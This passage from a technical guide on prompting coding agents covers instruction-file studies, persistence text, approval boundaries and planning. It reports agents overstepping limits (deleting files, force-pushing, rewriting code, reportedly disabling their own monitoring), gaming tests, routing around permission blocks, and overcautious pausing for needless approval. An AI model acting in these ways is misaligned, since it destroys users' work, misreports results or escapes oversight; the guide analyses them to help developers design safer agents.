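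The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project, with five tasks ranging from a single function to a dashboard page. McMillan varied four features of the instruction files.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
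| Number of instruction files | 1, 2, 4 | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and number of files, the data rule out only effects larger than about 6 points.

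Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines and says that longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's result is evidence against a penalty for length alone, at least up to 500 lines. But McMillan's longer files consisted mostly of padding around one simple rule. Real files usually grow because teams add rules, and in MTAC-IFBench agents met a smaller share of their constraints as rules accumulated. The number of rules that apply at once is probably a better guide to adherence than the number of lines.

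The task affected how often agents followed the instruction more than any feature of the file did. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building the dashboard but only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. The model also made a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.8 points below Sonnet 4.6 with the same file.

### Adherence within a session

McMillan also found that the odds of compliance (the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance) fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote in a session. An agent that starts at 90% compliance has odds of 9 to 1. Ten functions later, the odds are 9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The probability falls further for an agent that starts nearer 50%. One that starts at 60% drops to about 46% after ten functions.

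This smooth curve averages tasks that behaved very differently. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function on the dashboard task and 4.5% on the sidebar task. On a login task, compliance fell early and then recovered, leaving no overall trend. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and agents still added the comment to 55% of later functions.

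The trend also depends partly on what kind of code the agent writes late in a session. On the dashboard task, compliance in component files (reusable pieces of the interface) fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but it stayed high throughout in page and layout files.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data, not through a planned test. Results on a second codebase and with Opus 4.6 pointed in the same direction, but the decline still needs a study designed to test it. Every session was also a single turn, whereas real work often involves several turns and compaction. For now, the finding is a good reason to check the last functions of a long change as carefully as the first.

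### Why one study finds savings and another finds costs

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding*, reached a more favourable conclusion about efficiency. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md files. With the files, median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (29%) and median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (17%). Median input hardly changed.

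The researchers inspected 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they did not measure whether the code was correct, so the agent could have become faster partly by checking less. They selected instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a project description, and limited the code changes to 100 lines in at most five files. Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs with a closely related model in the same harness, so a difference between agents is unlikely to explain the disagreement on its own.

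The effect of an instruction file may depend partly on its content. An instruction to run tests adds work, but a warning that the test suite is slow can reduce it. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. In one repository, the instruction file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per session. With the file in every prompt, the average fell to 2.44 and running time fell by 23%.

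This result comes from very few tasks, and Khatri found it only while trying to explain the running times. Codex showed no such saving. In a repository with a faster test suite, Claude Code was slightly slower with the file.

Khatri's main question was whether the way an agent receives the information affects success. The experiment compared giving the agent no file, including the whole AGENTS.md in every prompt, and providing topic pages that the agent could open when needed. Claude Code was tested on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with each task run three times under each condition, for 288 scored runs.

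| Information supplied | Claude Code, solved (%) | Codex, solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Topic pages on demand | 55.6 | 52.9 |

None of the differences was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it had a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. For two of the three repositories, the topic pages had 10 to 18 times as many words as the instruction file, so the last row does not isolate the effect of loading on demand.

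Khatri's reading of the failures is more informative. In one near miss, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it picked up the rule from the existing code but connected the check incorrectly. A file of project conventions would not have prevented either mistake. The hard part of these tasks was designing and writing the code, which helps explain how such a file can change an agent's commands and style while leaving its success rate about the same.

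### When the file is out of date

Agents tend to follow these files, so an error in one can do real harm. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites Treude and Baltes, who found that the instruction files in 23.0% of 356 repositories referred to code that no longer existed. Large projects have the same problem. After Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React framework, one of its skills gave the wrong version, 18, for 13 days.

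That example comes from Xu and Wu's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, which also measured how agents respond. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For instance, the file might call for `print` for status messages while every module used a logging library. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice.

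The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices between the two conventions. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu then added their one-sentence instruction to give existing code precedence and report each inconsistency. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported the conflicts in every run. Codex stopped rewriting old code, and all tests passed.

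The sentence was right for these projects because the file was always the outdated source. Many teams have the opposite problem, where the file describes a new convention and most of the code still uses the old one. The same sentence would be an instruction to keep writing old-style code. Xu and Wu did not test this case. A team in the middle of a migration could keep the request to report inconsistencies and state which convention new code must follow.

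Outdated descriptions are also hard to notice, because the resulting code can look fine. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a game project in which a document still referred to character statistics that the developers had moved to a new system. The agent connected the damage calculations to the old system, and the error appeared only in testing. The project now runs a script at the start of each session that warns the agent if source files have changed without an update to the matching document.

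### Rules with checks behind them

Instruction files don't enforce their rules, so an agent can miss one even when it is current and clear. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested how much automatic checks add. Its system uses language models to turn each rule into a small program. For a rule against running `npm run compile`, it puts a wrapper in front of the real npm command. When the agent tries the forbidden command, the wrapper blocks it and prints the rule, so the agent can choose another way. Other checks look for banned code patterns or for imports that cross the project's internal boundaries.

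Sharma ran GPT-5.2 in OpenCode on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. A language model wrote the AGENTS.md files from the projects' existing documentation and settings, and every run included the file. The table shows the share of final code changes with no detected violation and the share of tasks solved.

| Condition | No violations (%) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0 | 53.0 |
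| File plus a second model as critic | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| File plus automatic checks | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The gain from automatic checks is partly a result of the study's design, because the agent with checks could correct its work for up to five rounds using the same checks that produced the final score, while the agent with only the file had no correction rounds. The checks also make mistakes. People confirmed about 83% of a sample of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code. The rise in tasks solved (*p* = 0.031) is better evidence of a real benefit, because it was measured with separate tests.

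The critic's poor result needs confirmation. Sharma reports exactly the same figures for that condition, 151 clean changes and 1.01 violations per change, whether the automatic checks or the critic judged the changes. Two methods this different are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend backing instruction files with automated enforcement. OpenAI's *Customization* suggests pairing AGENTS.md with type checkers, linters (programs that check code style) and hooks that run before each commit. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends a hook to block any action that must never happen. Most teams can use tools they already have. For example, if a formatter runs automatically before each commit, formatting no longer depends on the agent running it.

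### What to put where

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that agents need and cannot find in the README, such as unusual conventions. Anthropic suggests adding an entry when Claude makes the same mistake a second time or when the user repeats a correction from the last session. It also recommends writing instructions that someone could verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

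Applied to the leap-year repository, this advice might lead to the following choices.

| Information | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Run only the calendar tests; the full suite takes 25 minutes" | Root instruction file | It affects most sessions, and the agent would otherwise learn it by waiting |
| "Add a line to the changelog with every fix" | Root instruction file | The code does not reveal the requirement |
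| "Store all dates in UTC" | Instruction file in the calendar folder, or a rule with a file pattern | It matters only for that code |
| A nine-step release procedure | Skill | Few sessions need it, and the request makes clear when it applies |
| "Format the code before each commit" | Commit hook | A program can do this every time |
| A list of folders and their contents | README, or nowhere | The agent can list the folders, and the description may go out of date |

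A ban on editing the tests folder doesn't belong in a skill, because the agent could break the rule in a session where it never loads the skill. Even if the agent loads the skill, it may not follow it. In OctoBench, models did much worse on constraints from skills than on those from memory.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) warns that if an instruction file points to another document without explaining why, an agent may ignore the path or load a large document unnecessarily. "Read docs/timezones.md before changing how dates are parsed" is more useful than the path alone.

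A generated file can be a reasonable first draft if someone edits it. Anthropic advises refining the output of /init with instructions that Claude would not discover on its own, but Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now. Deleting the overview and anything that repeats the README would address the main weakness they found.

### Finding the file behind an unexpected pause

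Suppose Claude Code reads dates.py and then stops to ask whether it may change a public function, although the user has already asked for the fix. The root instruction file has no rule that requires it to ask. The cause could be a line in the calendar folder's file, which loaded only when Claude Code opened dates.py, or a line in the user's personal file, which nobody else on the team can see. The following steps help to find the cause.

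1. Check whether the model or the harness stopped. If the harness is showing a permission prompt, the cause is a setting, and editing the instruction files will not help.
2. Ask the agent which instruction made it stop, and have it name the file and quote the line. Then look for the line in the file, because the model's explanation may be wrong.
3. List what loaded. In Claude Code, the command `/context all` shows the instruction files under "Memory files". For Codex, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* suggests looking for an AGENTS.override.md higher in the directory tree or in the user's Codex folder, since it replaces the ordinary file beside it.
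4. Search those files, and any skill the agent used, for words such as "ask", "confirm", "approval" and "before changing".
5. Remove the suspected line and compare several runs of the same task with and without it.
6. If the line was the cause, rewrite it to state when it applies. For example, "Ask before changing a public function's arguments" lets the agent fix the leap-year rule and still protects the code that calls the function.

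A regular audit can catch some of these problems earlier. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has had a `/doctor prompt-audit` command that looks for contradictions between files, references to missing files or commands, and instructions written for older models. It covers personal files and skills as well as the project's files. It proposes edits without applying them, and the team still has to decide which of two contradictory rules it wants.

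## Persistence, clarifying questions and permission to act

An agent can stop too early, either by leaving work unfinished or by asking about something the user has already requested. It can also go too far, by changing code that the request did not mention or taking an irreversible step. Instructions that correct one mistake can encourage the other, so the right instructions depend on which mistake a model tends to make, and this has changed several times since 2025.

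### Stopping early and going too far

If an agent fixes dates.py and writes "Next, I'll run the tests" without calling a tool, its turn ends before the tests run. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 can end turns this way on complex, unattended work. The model also sometimes asks "Shall I apply this?" about a step the request already covered. A user who is present can quickly reply "go ahead", but if the user started the job in the evening and left, work may stop until morning.

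Long sessions can also cause a model to stop early. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 occasionally suggested starting a new session or trimmed its own work, most often when the harness showed it a countdown of remaining tokens. The company advises hiding the countdown where possible, and otherwise telling the model that it has ample context left.

Overreach ranges from harmless to serious. Claude Fable 5 occasionally drafted an email nobody had requested or, as a precaution, created backup git branches, which take one command to delete. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 might delete files, post to external services or force-push, which overwrites a repository's shared history and can destroy a colleague's work.

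Anthropic's guides for newer models still cover both mistakes. The Claude Haiku 5.5 guide discusses early stopping in long agent prompts, and the Claude Sonnet 5.5 guide discusses initiative and scope.

### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

The best-known result on persistence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, published in April 2025. It recommends three reminders for agent prompts:

- **Persistence:** keep going until the user's query is completely resolved, and end the turn only when sure that the problem is solved.
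- **Tool use:** read files to find missing information instead of guessing.
- **Planning (optional):** plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

OpenAI reports that these reminders raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score by "close to 20%" and turned the model from something like a chatbot into a much more eager agent.

The 20% figure covers all three reminders together. In the same guide, OpenAI credits explicit planning with a 4% gain but gives no separate figure for persistence. It is also unclear whether the 20% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. GPT-4.1's best reported score was 55%. If the reminders accounted for the whole rise to that score, the model started at about 46% (relative) or 35% (percentage points). Both starting points are guesses, because the best score came from a much longer prompt with an eight-step workflow.

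GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, and developers have since trained models specifically for long agent runs. The result is good evidence that one 2025 model needed to be told it was working as an agent, but it is not a reason to expect a similar gain from a current model.

The guide's sample output shows why the wording could matter. The test request contained only the bug report "Typerror...". GPT-4.1 replied that this was too vague to start debugging right away and listed what it needed to find out. In the same response it requested a listing of the project folder, which kept the turn open. Without that tool call, the message would have gone back to the user as a request for more detail.

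### How persistence text changed

For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI kept the persistence reminder almost word for word but strengthened it by telling the model never to hand back to the user because of uncertainty. Instead, the model was to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards.

The prompt's justification was that the model could "always adjust later". This is true of an edit that git can reverse, but not of a deleted database or a sent email. OpenAI addressed this difference elsewhere in the guide by recommending a separate uncertainty threshold for each tool, so that an agent stops to ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before deleting a file than before searching for text.

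OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) went further, because GPT-5.1 sometimes ended long tasks without a complete solution. Its sample text told the model to be "extremely biased for action" and to make the change when a directive was somewhat ambiguous. If the user asked "should we do x?" and the model's answer was yes, the model was also supposed to do x.

Later guides emphasize limits more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, GPT-5.2 benefits from explicit limits on scope and handles ambiguity better when the prompt covers clarification. In a sample prompt for GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells the model to keep questions narrow and ask them only when guessing a missing detail could significantly change the result or cause real harm.

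By July 2026, OpenAI was saying that GPT-5.6 could be proactive and persistent without being told to. Its main advice was to define which actions each kind of request authorises, so that the model would continue with safe work and stop before external, destructive or costly steps.

GPT-6 Astra again needed prompts that encourage it to keep working. OpenAI says it is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions, so it can stop when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to infer the user's intent, favour action and persist until the goal is complete, except where a step is clearly destructive or irreversible.

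These changes make it risky to copy old persistence instructions. An instruction written to limit Astra's questions could push GPT-5.6, which already proceeds readily, into work the user did not want. A long list of required confirmations written for GPT-5.6 could make Astra pause more often.

The texts can require opposite responses to the same message. Suppose a user asks, "Should we change the leap-year rule?" Under the GPT-5.1 text, an agent that thinks the answer is yes edits dates.py, but under the GPT-5.6 policy it should inspect the code and report, because the user asked a question.

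### Claude Fable 5.1's text, part by part

Anthropic's best-developed example is a prompt for agents running Claude Fable 5.1 unattended, which begins "You are operating autonomously". Anthropic had offered a shorter version for rare cases of early stopping in Claude Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it combined that version with a separate instruction on boundaries and added explicit reasons to stop.

The table paraphrases each part in order. The last column gives possible drawbacks, of which Anthropic itself mentions only the loss of questions.

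| Part of the text | What it does | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works autonomously; the user is not watching and cannot answer mid-task, so asking permission blocks the work | Gives the reason for continuing | Fewer questions about ambiguous requests; untrue in a live session |
| Proceed with reversible actions that follow from the request | Removes pauses before ordinary edits and test runs | The model has to judge what is reversible |
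| Stop only for destructive actions or scope changes that the user must decide | Keeps two clear reasons to stop | Does not mention external actions such as posting a comment |
| Offer follow-ups after the task, but do not ask permission before doing it | Moves optional ideas to the end | The user may see a poor approach only after the agent has used it |
| If the user is asking a question, describing a problem or thinking out loud, report and stop | Prevents unrequested fixes | The model has to distinguish a question from a request |
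| Before ending, check the last paragraph; if it contains a plan, question or promise, do that work now | Catches endings such as "Next, I'll…" | May discourage a useful question |
| Retry after errors and find missing information | Prevents a stop at the first failed command | The model may try to get around a deliberate block |
| Do not stop because the session is long | Counters concern about running out of context | May continue a session that would benefit from a fresh start |
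| End only when the task is complete or only the user can supply what is missing | Defines when the turn should end | Leaves no clear exit from an impossible task |
| Before restarts, deletions or configuration edits, check that the evidence supports that action | Guards against acting on a mistaken diagnosis | Takes some extra investigation |

Anthropic attributes much of the effect to the opening sentence, which it says informs the model that nobody is watching, and advises keeping that sentence as written. The second sentence actually contains that information, so a team that shortens the text should keep both. Anthropic gives no measurements, but the effect is plausible because the information explains why a question would be useless, and a model can apply that reason to situations that the other sentences do not list.

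The exception for questions also needs to stay, because the check of the last paragraph treats an analysis as possibly unfinished work. Without the exception, an agent that has correctly explained why test_leap_year fails might go on to fix the code.

The main drawback of the text is that it can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, as Anthropic warns. Suppose a user writes "Add support for the old calendar" and leaves for the night. The user could mean the Julian calendar or an old module in the repository, and an agent that never asks may build the wrong feature overnight.

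Anthropic's companion text on scope allows some of these questions again. It tells the model to make routine choices itself and check in only when different readings would lead to materially different work. If a question arises partway, the model should first do everything that does not depend on the answer. It should then state its assumption, or end the turn with the question if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. A team with limited space can use the autonomy text alone, as Anthropic suggests, but loses this guidance.

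If a product needs confirmation for particular actions, Anthropic advises listing them just after the opening sentence. In a live session, a team could replace the claim that the user is away with an accurate one, such as "The user is present but prefers you to finish routine work before asking questions." Anthropic says to leave that part unchanged, so the new wording needs its own test.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section on finishing the whole task. It also has guidance on caution that builds up and on approvals, the latter for developers who approve steps as the agent works or whose system prompt contains approval rules. The Fable 5.1 text is therefore only a starting point for tests on the newer model.

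### When a question is worth asking

A question saves time if the expected cost of guessing exceeds the cost of waiting for an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, *R* the cost of a wrong guess and *W* the cost of waiting. The agent should ask when:

*p* × *R* > *W*

Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of misreading the request, a mistake would take an hour to fix, and the user can answer in five minutes. Guessing would lose 12 minutes on average, which is longer than the wait for an answer, so the agent should ask. If the user is asleep for eight hours, the agent should proceed and record its assumption. But if a wrong guess would delete the only copy of some data, the potential loss is so large that the agent should wait even then.

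This is why the model has good reason to change its behaviour when told that the user is away, and why one threshold does not suit every tool. However, the agent has to estimate all three quantities, and the prompt may be its only source for *R* and *W*. It cannot learn from the code that a customer is waiting for a release or that a test database contains irreplaceable data.

Longer tasks make guessing riskier. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes "unknowns" as points where the model must act on its best guess of what the user wants, and says that more work can bring more of them. If a task contains ten such choices and the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right in about 35% of runs. Some unknowns appear only late in the implementation, so questions at the start cannot remove them all.

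The user can reduce guessing by writing a better request. In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) advises handing over the whole task, describing what "done" looks like and saying when the agent should stop and ask. For the leap-year bug, the request could be: "Make test_leap_year pass by changing dates.py. Stop and ask if the fix would change what any public function returns."

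The timing of a question also matters. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6 Astra to complete all authorised work before asking, so that the user approves a concrete result. This works well for approval requests, where an agent can prepare a release, run the checks and ask only before publishing it. But if the question is about the goal, the agent may finish the wrong feature before learning which one the user meant. Anthropic's wording is better for such questions because it limits the agent to work that does not depend on the answer.

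According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra tends to ask non-blocking questions while it continues to work. These are most useful in a harness that shows them immediately and can deliver the user's answer during the turn. Otherwise, the user may not see the question until after the agent has acted on its own assumption.

When an agent proceeds on an assumption, it should build one version rather than several. Anthropic suggests telling Claude Fable 5.1 to implement the interpretation of the request that the wording and surrounding code most directly support, and to state the assumption in its summary. The user then has one decision to check and less code to review.

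### Approval boundaries by kind of request

An approval boundary works best when it depends on what the user asked for. OpenAI's short policy for GPT-5.6 separates requests for information from requests for changes, and requires confirmation for external writes, destructive actions, purchases and material expansions of scope. The table applies this policy to the leap-year repository.

| User's request | What the agent may do alone | What needs confirmation |
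|---|---|---|
| "Why does test_leap_year fail?" | Read the code, run the test and explain the cause | Editing dates.py |
| "Fix test_leap_year." | Edit the function and run the relevant tests | Replacing the date library or deleting stored dates |
| "Fix it and publish a new version." | Make the fix, update the changelog and build the package | Uploading the package |

In the last row, the user has already asked the agent to publish, but the policy, read literally, still requires confirmation because an upload is an external write. OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra instead requires no permission for anything the user has already authorised in the session. A team should state which rule it wants. For example, "A request that names the package and version is permission to publish it" avoids a redundant question without authorising other uploads.

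The boundary between local and external work also needs care. OpenAI's prompt for Astra lets the model create draft pull requests on its own. Anthropic's sample prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 requires confirmation before pushing code or commenting on pull requests, because other people can see the result. Creating a draft pull request on GitHub normally involves pushing a branch, so combining the two prompts would give the model conflicting rules.

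According to OpenAI, repeating phrases such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can cause GPT-5.6 to request approval for safe, expected actions. A likely reason is that the shorter reminders omit the conditions for when to ask. For example, the system prompt might contain "Ask before writing to external services", while a skill contains only "Ask before making changes". An agent that follows the skill literally would have to ask before correcting one line of dates.py.

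OpenAI advises keeping the policy in one place, stating each rule once and naming the safe actions. These include reading files, inspecting logs, editing code within scope and running tests. Anthropic says a brief instruction is enough for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's example instruction lets the model pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide.

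Anthropic provides two sample prompts for setting Claude's default behaviour. One tells Claude to implement changes unless the user's wording suggests otherwise, which suits an agent that works through a list of assigned bugs. The other is for teams that may want a more cautious default. It tells Claude to research and recommend until the user clearly requests a change, which suits a tool for exploring unfamiliar code.

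### The case against strong persistence text

Some tasks have no acceptable solution, so any strong persistence instruction should allow the agent to stop and report the problem. OpenAI's long GPT-4.1 prompt told the model never to end its turn without having solved the problem. If test_leap_year itself is wrong, the useful result is a report of the error. An agent that isn't allowed to stop there has a reason to force the test to pass, perhaps by adding a special case for the expected answer. Anthropic recommends telling Claude to report an infeasible task or an incorrect test instead of working around it.

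Persistence also becomes more dangerous when an agent meets an obstacle. In its sample prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warns against using destructive actions as a shortcut, such as using the `--no-verify` option, which skips checks before a commit, or discarding unfamiliar files that may be someone's unfinished work. Both can help an agent finish its task, so an instruction that emphasizes only completion encourages them.

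Agents sometimes exceed a request, as when Codex rewrote existing code in Xu and Wu's tests. The results can look successful: in the flight-delay experiment, the highest-scoring runs broke the rules. OpenAI has also reported that agents took routine instructions as broader permission than it intended, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

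None of this evidence comes from comparing the same agent with and without persistence text, so it does not show that such text causes overreach. The argument against strong wording therefore depends mostly on reasoning and on the developers' warnings. Weak wording also has a drawback, since an agent that stops at midnight to ask whether it may run the tests makes no progress until the user wakes up and replies.

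Persistence instructions work better with specific limits on scope than with a general request to be careful. For example, Anthropic's instruction tells the agent to leave unrelated bugs alone unless the requested behaviour cannot work without fixing them, but still to implement everything the user asked for. This instruction did not measurably change Claude Fable 5.1's task success.

A team can measure both sides of the trade-off with a test set that includes four kinds of task:

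- clear tasks, to count how often the agent stops without finishing;
- ambiguous tasks with two very different solutions, to count how often it asks or states its assumption;
- requests for an explanation, to count how often it edits files;
- tasks near an unrelated bug, to count how often it changes code outside the request.

If a test set has only clear tasks, the most insistent prompt wording will tend to score best, because stopping is never correct. The team should also include a task that the agent cannot complete, and check whether the agent reports the problem or invents a way around it.

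### What only permissions can enforce

A rule such as "ask before publishing" makes an unauthorised release less likely, but the model can still misread or overlook the rule. The harness can prevent the release by withholding the password needed to publish, or by pausing the command until a person approves it.

Anthropic makes this distinction in its advice on payments. It provides a system prompt that tells Claude to prepare payment requests and leave their release to a person, but warns that the text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". A person should therefore approve every call to a tool that can move money. If an agent must never pay, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can queue payment requests but none that can send them. Similarly, a coding agent could have a tool that requests a deployment but no access to the production servers.

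Prompt rules and permissions can also conflict. Suppose an agent's only payment tool waits for a person's approval. The person sees the request only after the agent calls the tool, but Anthropic's prompt forbids that call, so the request never appears. The same would happen if a coding agent's deployment command had a built-in approval step and its prompt included the rule "never run the deployment command". The prompt should instead instruct the agent to prepare everything, run the command and wait for the decision.

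The table shows how the work could be divided.

| Goal | What the prompt can request | What the harness or another system can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | Continue until the stated result is complete | Keep the loop running while a required test fails |
| Stay within scope | Change only what the request needs | Block writes outside chosen folders |
| Ask useful questions | Ask when different readings need different code | Very little, because recognising ambiguity takes judgment |
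| Avoid unapproved releases | Prepare the release, then seek approval | Withhold the credentials or require a person's approval |
| Protect shared data | Do not delete records | Provide a read-only account |

If an agent may write to dates.py, permissions won't block edits to that file that weren't part of the request. Scope therefore still depends on the prompt and on someone reviewing the changes. Forcing an agent to continue until a required test passes could increase the pressure to cheat if the test itself is wrong, so the harness needs a maximum number of attempts and a way for the agent to report a problem.

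Approval prompts also take up the user's time. In an interview with the Claude Code team that Willison published in July 2026, Thariq Shihipar recalls reading permission prompts when Claude Opus 4 was new, and says that auto mode now feels as if it has always been there. But with fewer prompts, a user has fewer chances to notice the agent overreaching as it happens. It makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that are hard to reverse, and to let the agent read, edit and test freely in a separate copy of the repository.

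A prompt should also explain what a permission refusal means. An agent told to retry after errors may treat a blocked command as another technical fault and look for a different command with the same effect. One possible instruction is: "If a permission check blocks an action, do not try another route to the same result. Finish any work that does not depend on the blocked action and report what remains." The developers' sample texts do not include this instruction, so a team should test it with a command that the harness always refuses.

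## Planning and keeping track of long tasks

In published experiments, asking a coding agent to write a plan before it starts has changed its success rate very little. Giving it a developer's procedure to follow has had larger effects, both good and bad. When a job is too long for the context window and the harness summarises the conversation, the summary usually keeps the task but often omits the user's rules about how to do it.

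### Four things called planning

Suppose a user asks an agent to replace the date library throughout the leap-year repository, a task that takes several hours. "Planning" could mean any of the following.

| Form | Who writes it | How it affects later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | The model, before it answers or acts | Later calls can build on it while it stays in the history, but the user cannot edit it |
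| Written plan | The model, in a message to the user | It stays in the prompt as ordinary text, and the user can correct it before any file changes |
| To-do list | The model, through a tool call | Each update puts the current list near the end of the prompt, and the harness can display it |
| Fixed procedure | The developer | In a prompt it is advice; in code, the harness decides which step comes next |

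Only code can force an agent to follow a procedure. Otherwise, the model chooses each action based on everything in its prompt, and after fifty tool calls a plan is a small part of that prompt.

### Planning in text on older models

The early evidence comes from models that did little or no private reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI credited explicit planning with a 4% gain on GPT-4.1, which could plan only in the text it wrote.

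In March 2025, Anthropic tested a "think" tool on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool only recorded a thought, which gave the model a place to check its instructions between a tool result and its next action. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the single-attempt success rate rose from 37.0% to 40.4% with the tool alone, and to 57.0% when Anthropic also added examples of how to reason about the airline's policies. Most of the gain came with the examples, but Anthropic did not test them without the tool. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note recommending the model's built-in thinking over the tool in most cases.

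OpenAI gave similar advice for GPT-5.1 in its "none" mode, which turns reasoning off. In a sample prompt, OpenAI told the model to plan extensively before each function call and reflect on the result. OpenAI said this could improve accuracy but published no figures. The advice now applies to fewer models, because OpenAI offers that mode on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a comparison of tool designs for coding agents, found that what it calls lightweight cognitive scaffolding had a limited effect on the agent's reasoning.

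### Plans the agent writes for itself

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared three setups on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent either had no explicit plan, wrote a plan and then worked in the ordinary loop with the plan in its prompt, or worked in a harness that enforced the plan. Of the enforced versions, the table shows the one that did best on these tasks, a hierarchical version in which an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and hands each to a worker. Figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

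| Model | Solved, no plan | Solved, plan in the prompt | Solved, plan enforced | Runs that kept to the plan in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 12.1 |

A plan in the prompt helped one model by about four points and made little or no difference to the others. The agents mostly did not follow the plans they had written. A run counted as following its plan if the agent performed every checkable step in the stated order, even with other actions in between. Agents followed longer plans less often. Qwen followed 47.9% of its shortest plans but only 13.6% of those with six or seven steps.

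The gains from enforcement are harder to interpret. Besides enforcing the order of the steps, the hierarchical version gave each subgoal to a separate worker, which may have helped for other reasons. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek's success rose from 48% with a plan in the prompt to 92% with an executor that tried several plans and kept the most promising result. Some of that gain comes from having several attempts.

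It is also hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On a sample of 100 household runs, two human reviewers agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic check agreed with them about as weakly. The percentages in the last column are therefore rough.

A plan that reads well is weak evidence that the work will succeed. On the household tasks, Oota and colleagues had a language model score each plan, and the correlation between score and success never exceeded 0.18. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on formal planning problems that take 2 to 30 actions to solve. The models often chose actions whose preconditions did not hold, and they rarely recognised an impossible task. The most expensive planning strategies raised cost by up to 20 to 30 times without improving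 average success.

None of this tests the plan mode of a product such as Claude Code with a current frontier model, or measures the main benefit of a written plan, which is that the user can catch a misunderstanding early. If the plan for the date library includes "convert the stored dates", a user who wanted only the code changed can object before the agent touches the data. A plan will not reveal every such problem, because some of what Anthropic calls unknowns appear only during the work.

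### To-do lists

A to-do list differs from a written plan because the model keeps changing it as it works. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guide recommends a to-do list tool for long tasks, reasoning that progress is hard to see when the plan stays inside the model's reasoning. The model sends a list of items, each with an ID, a short description and a status, and the harness stores the list.

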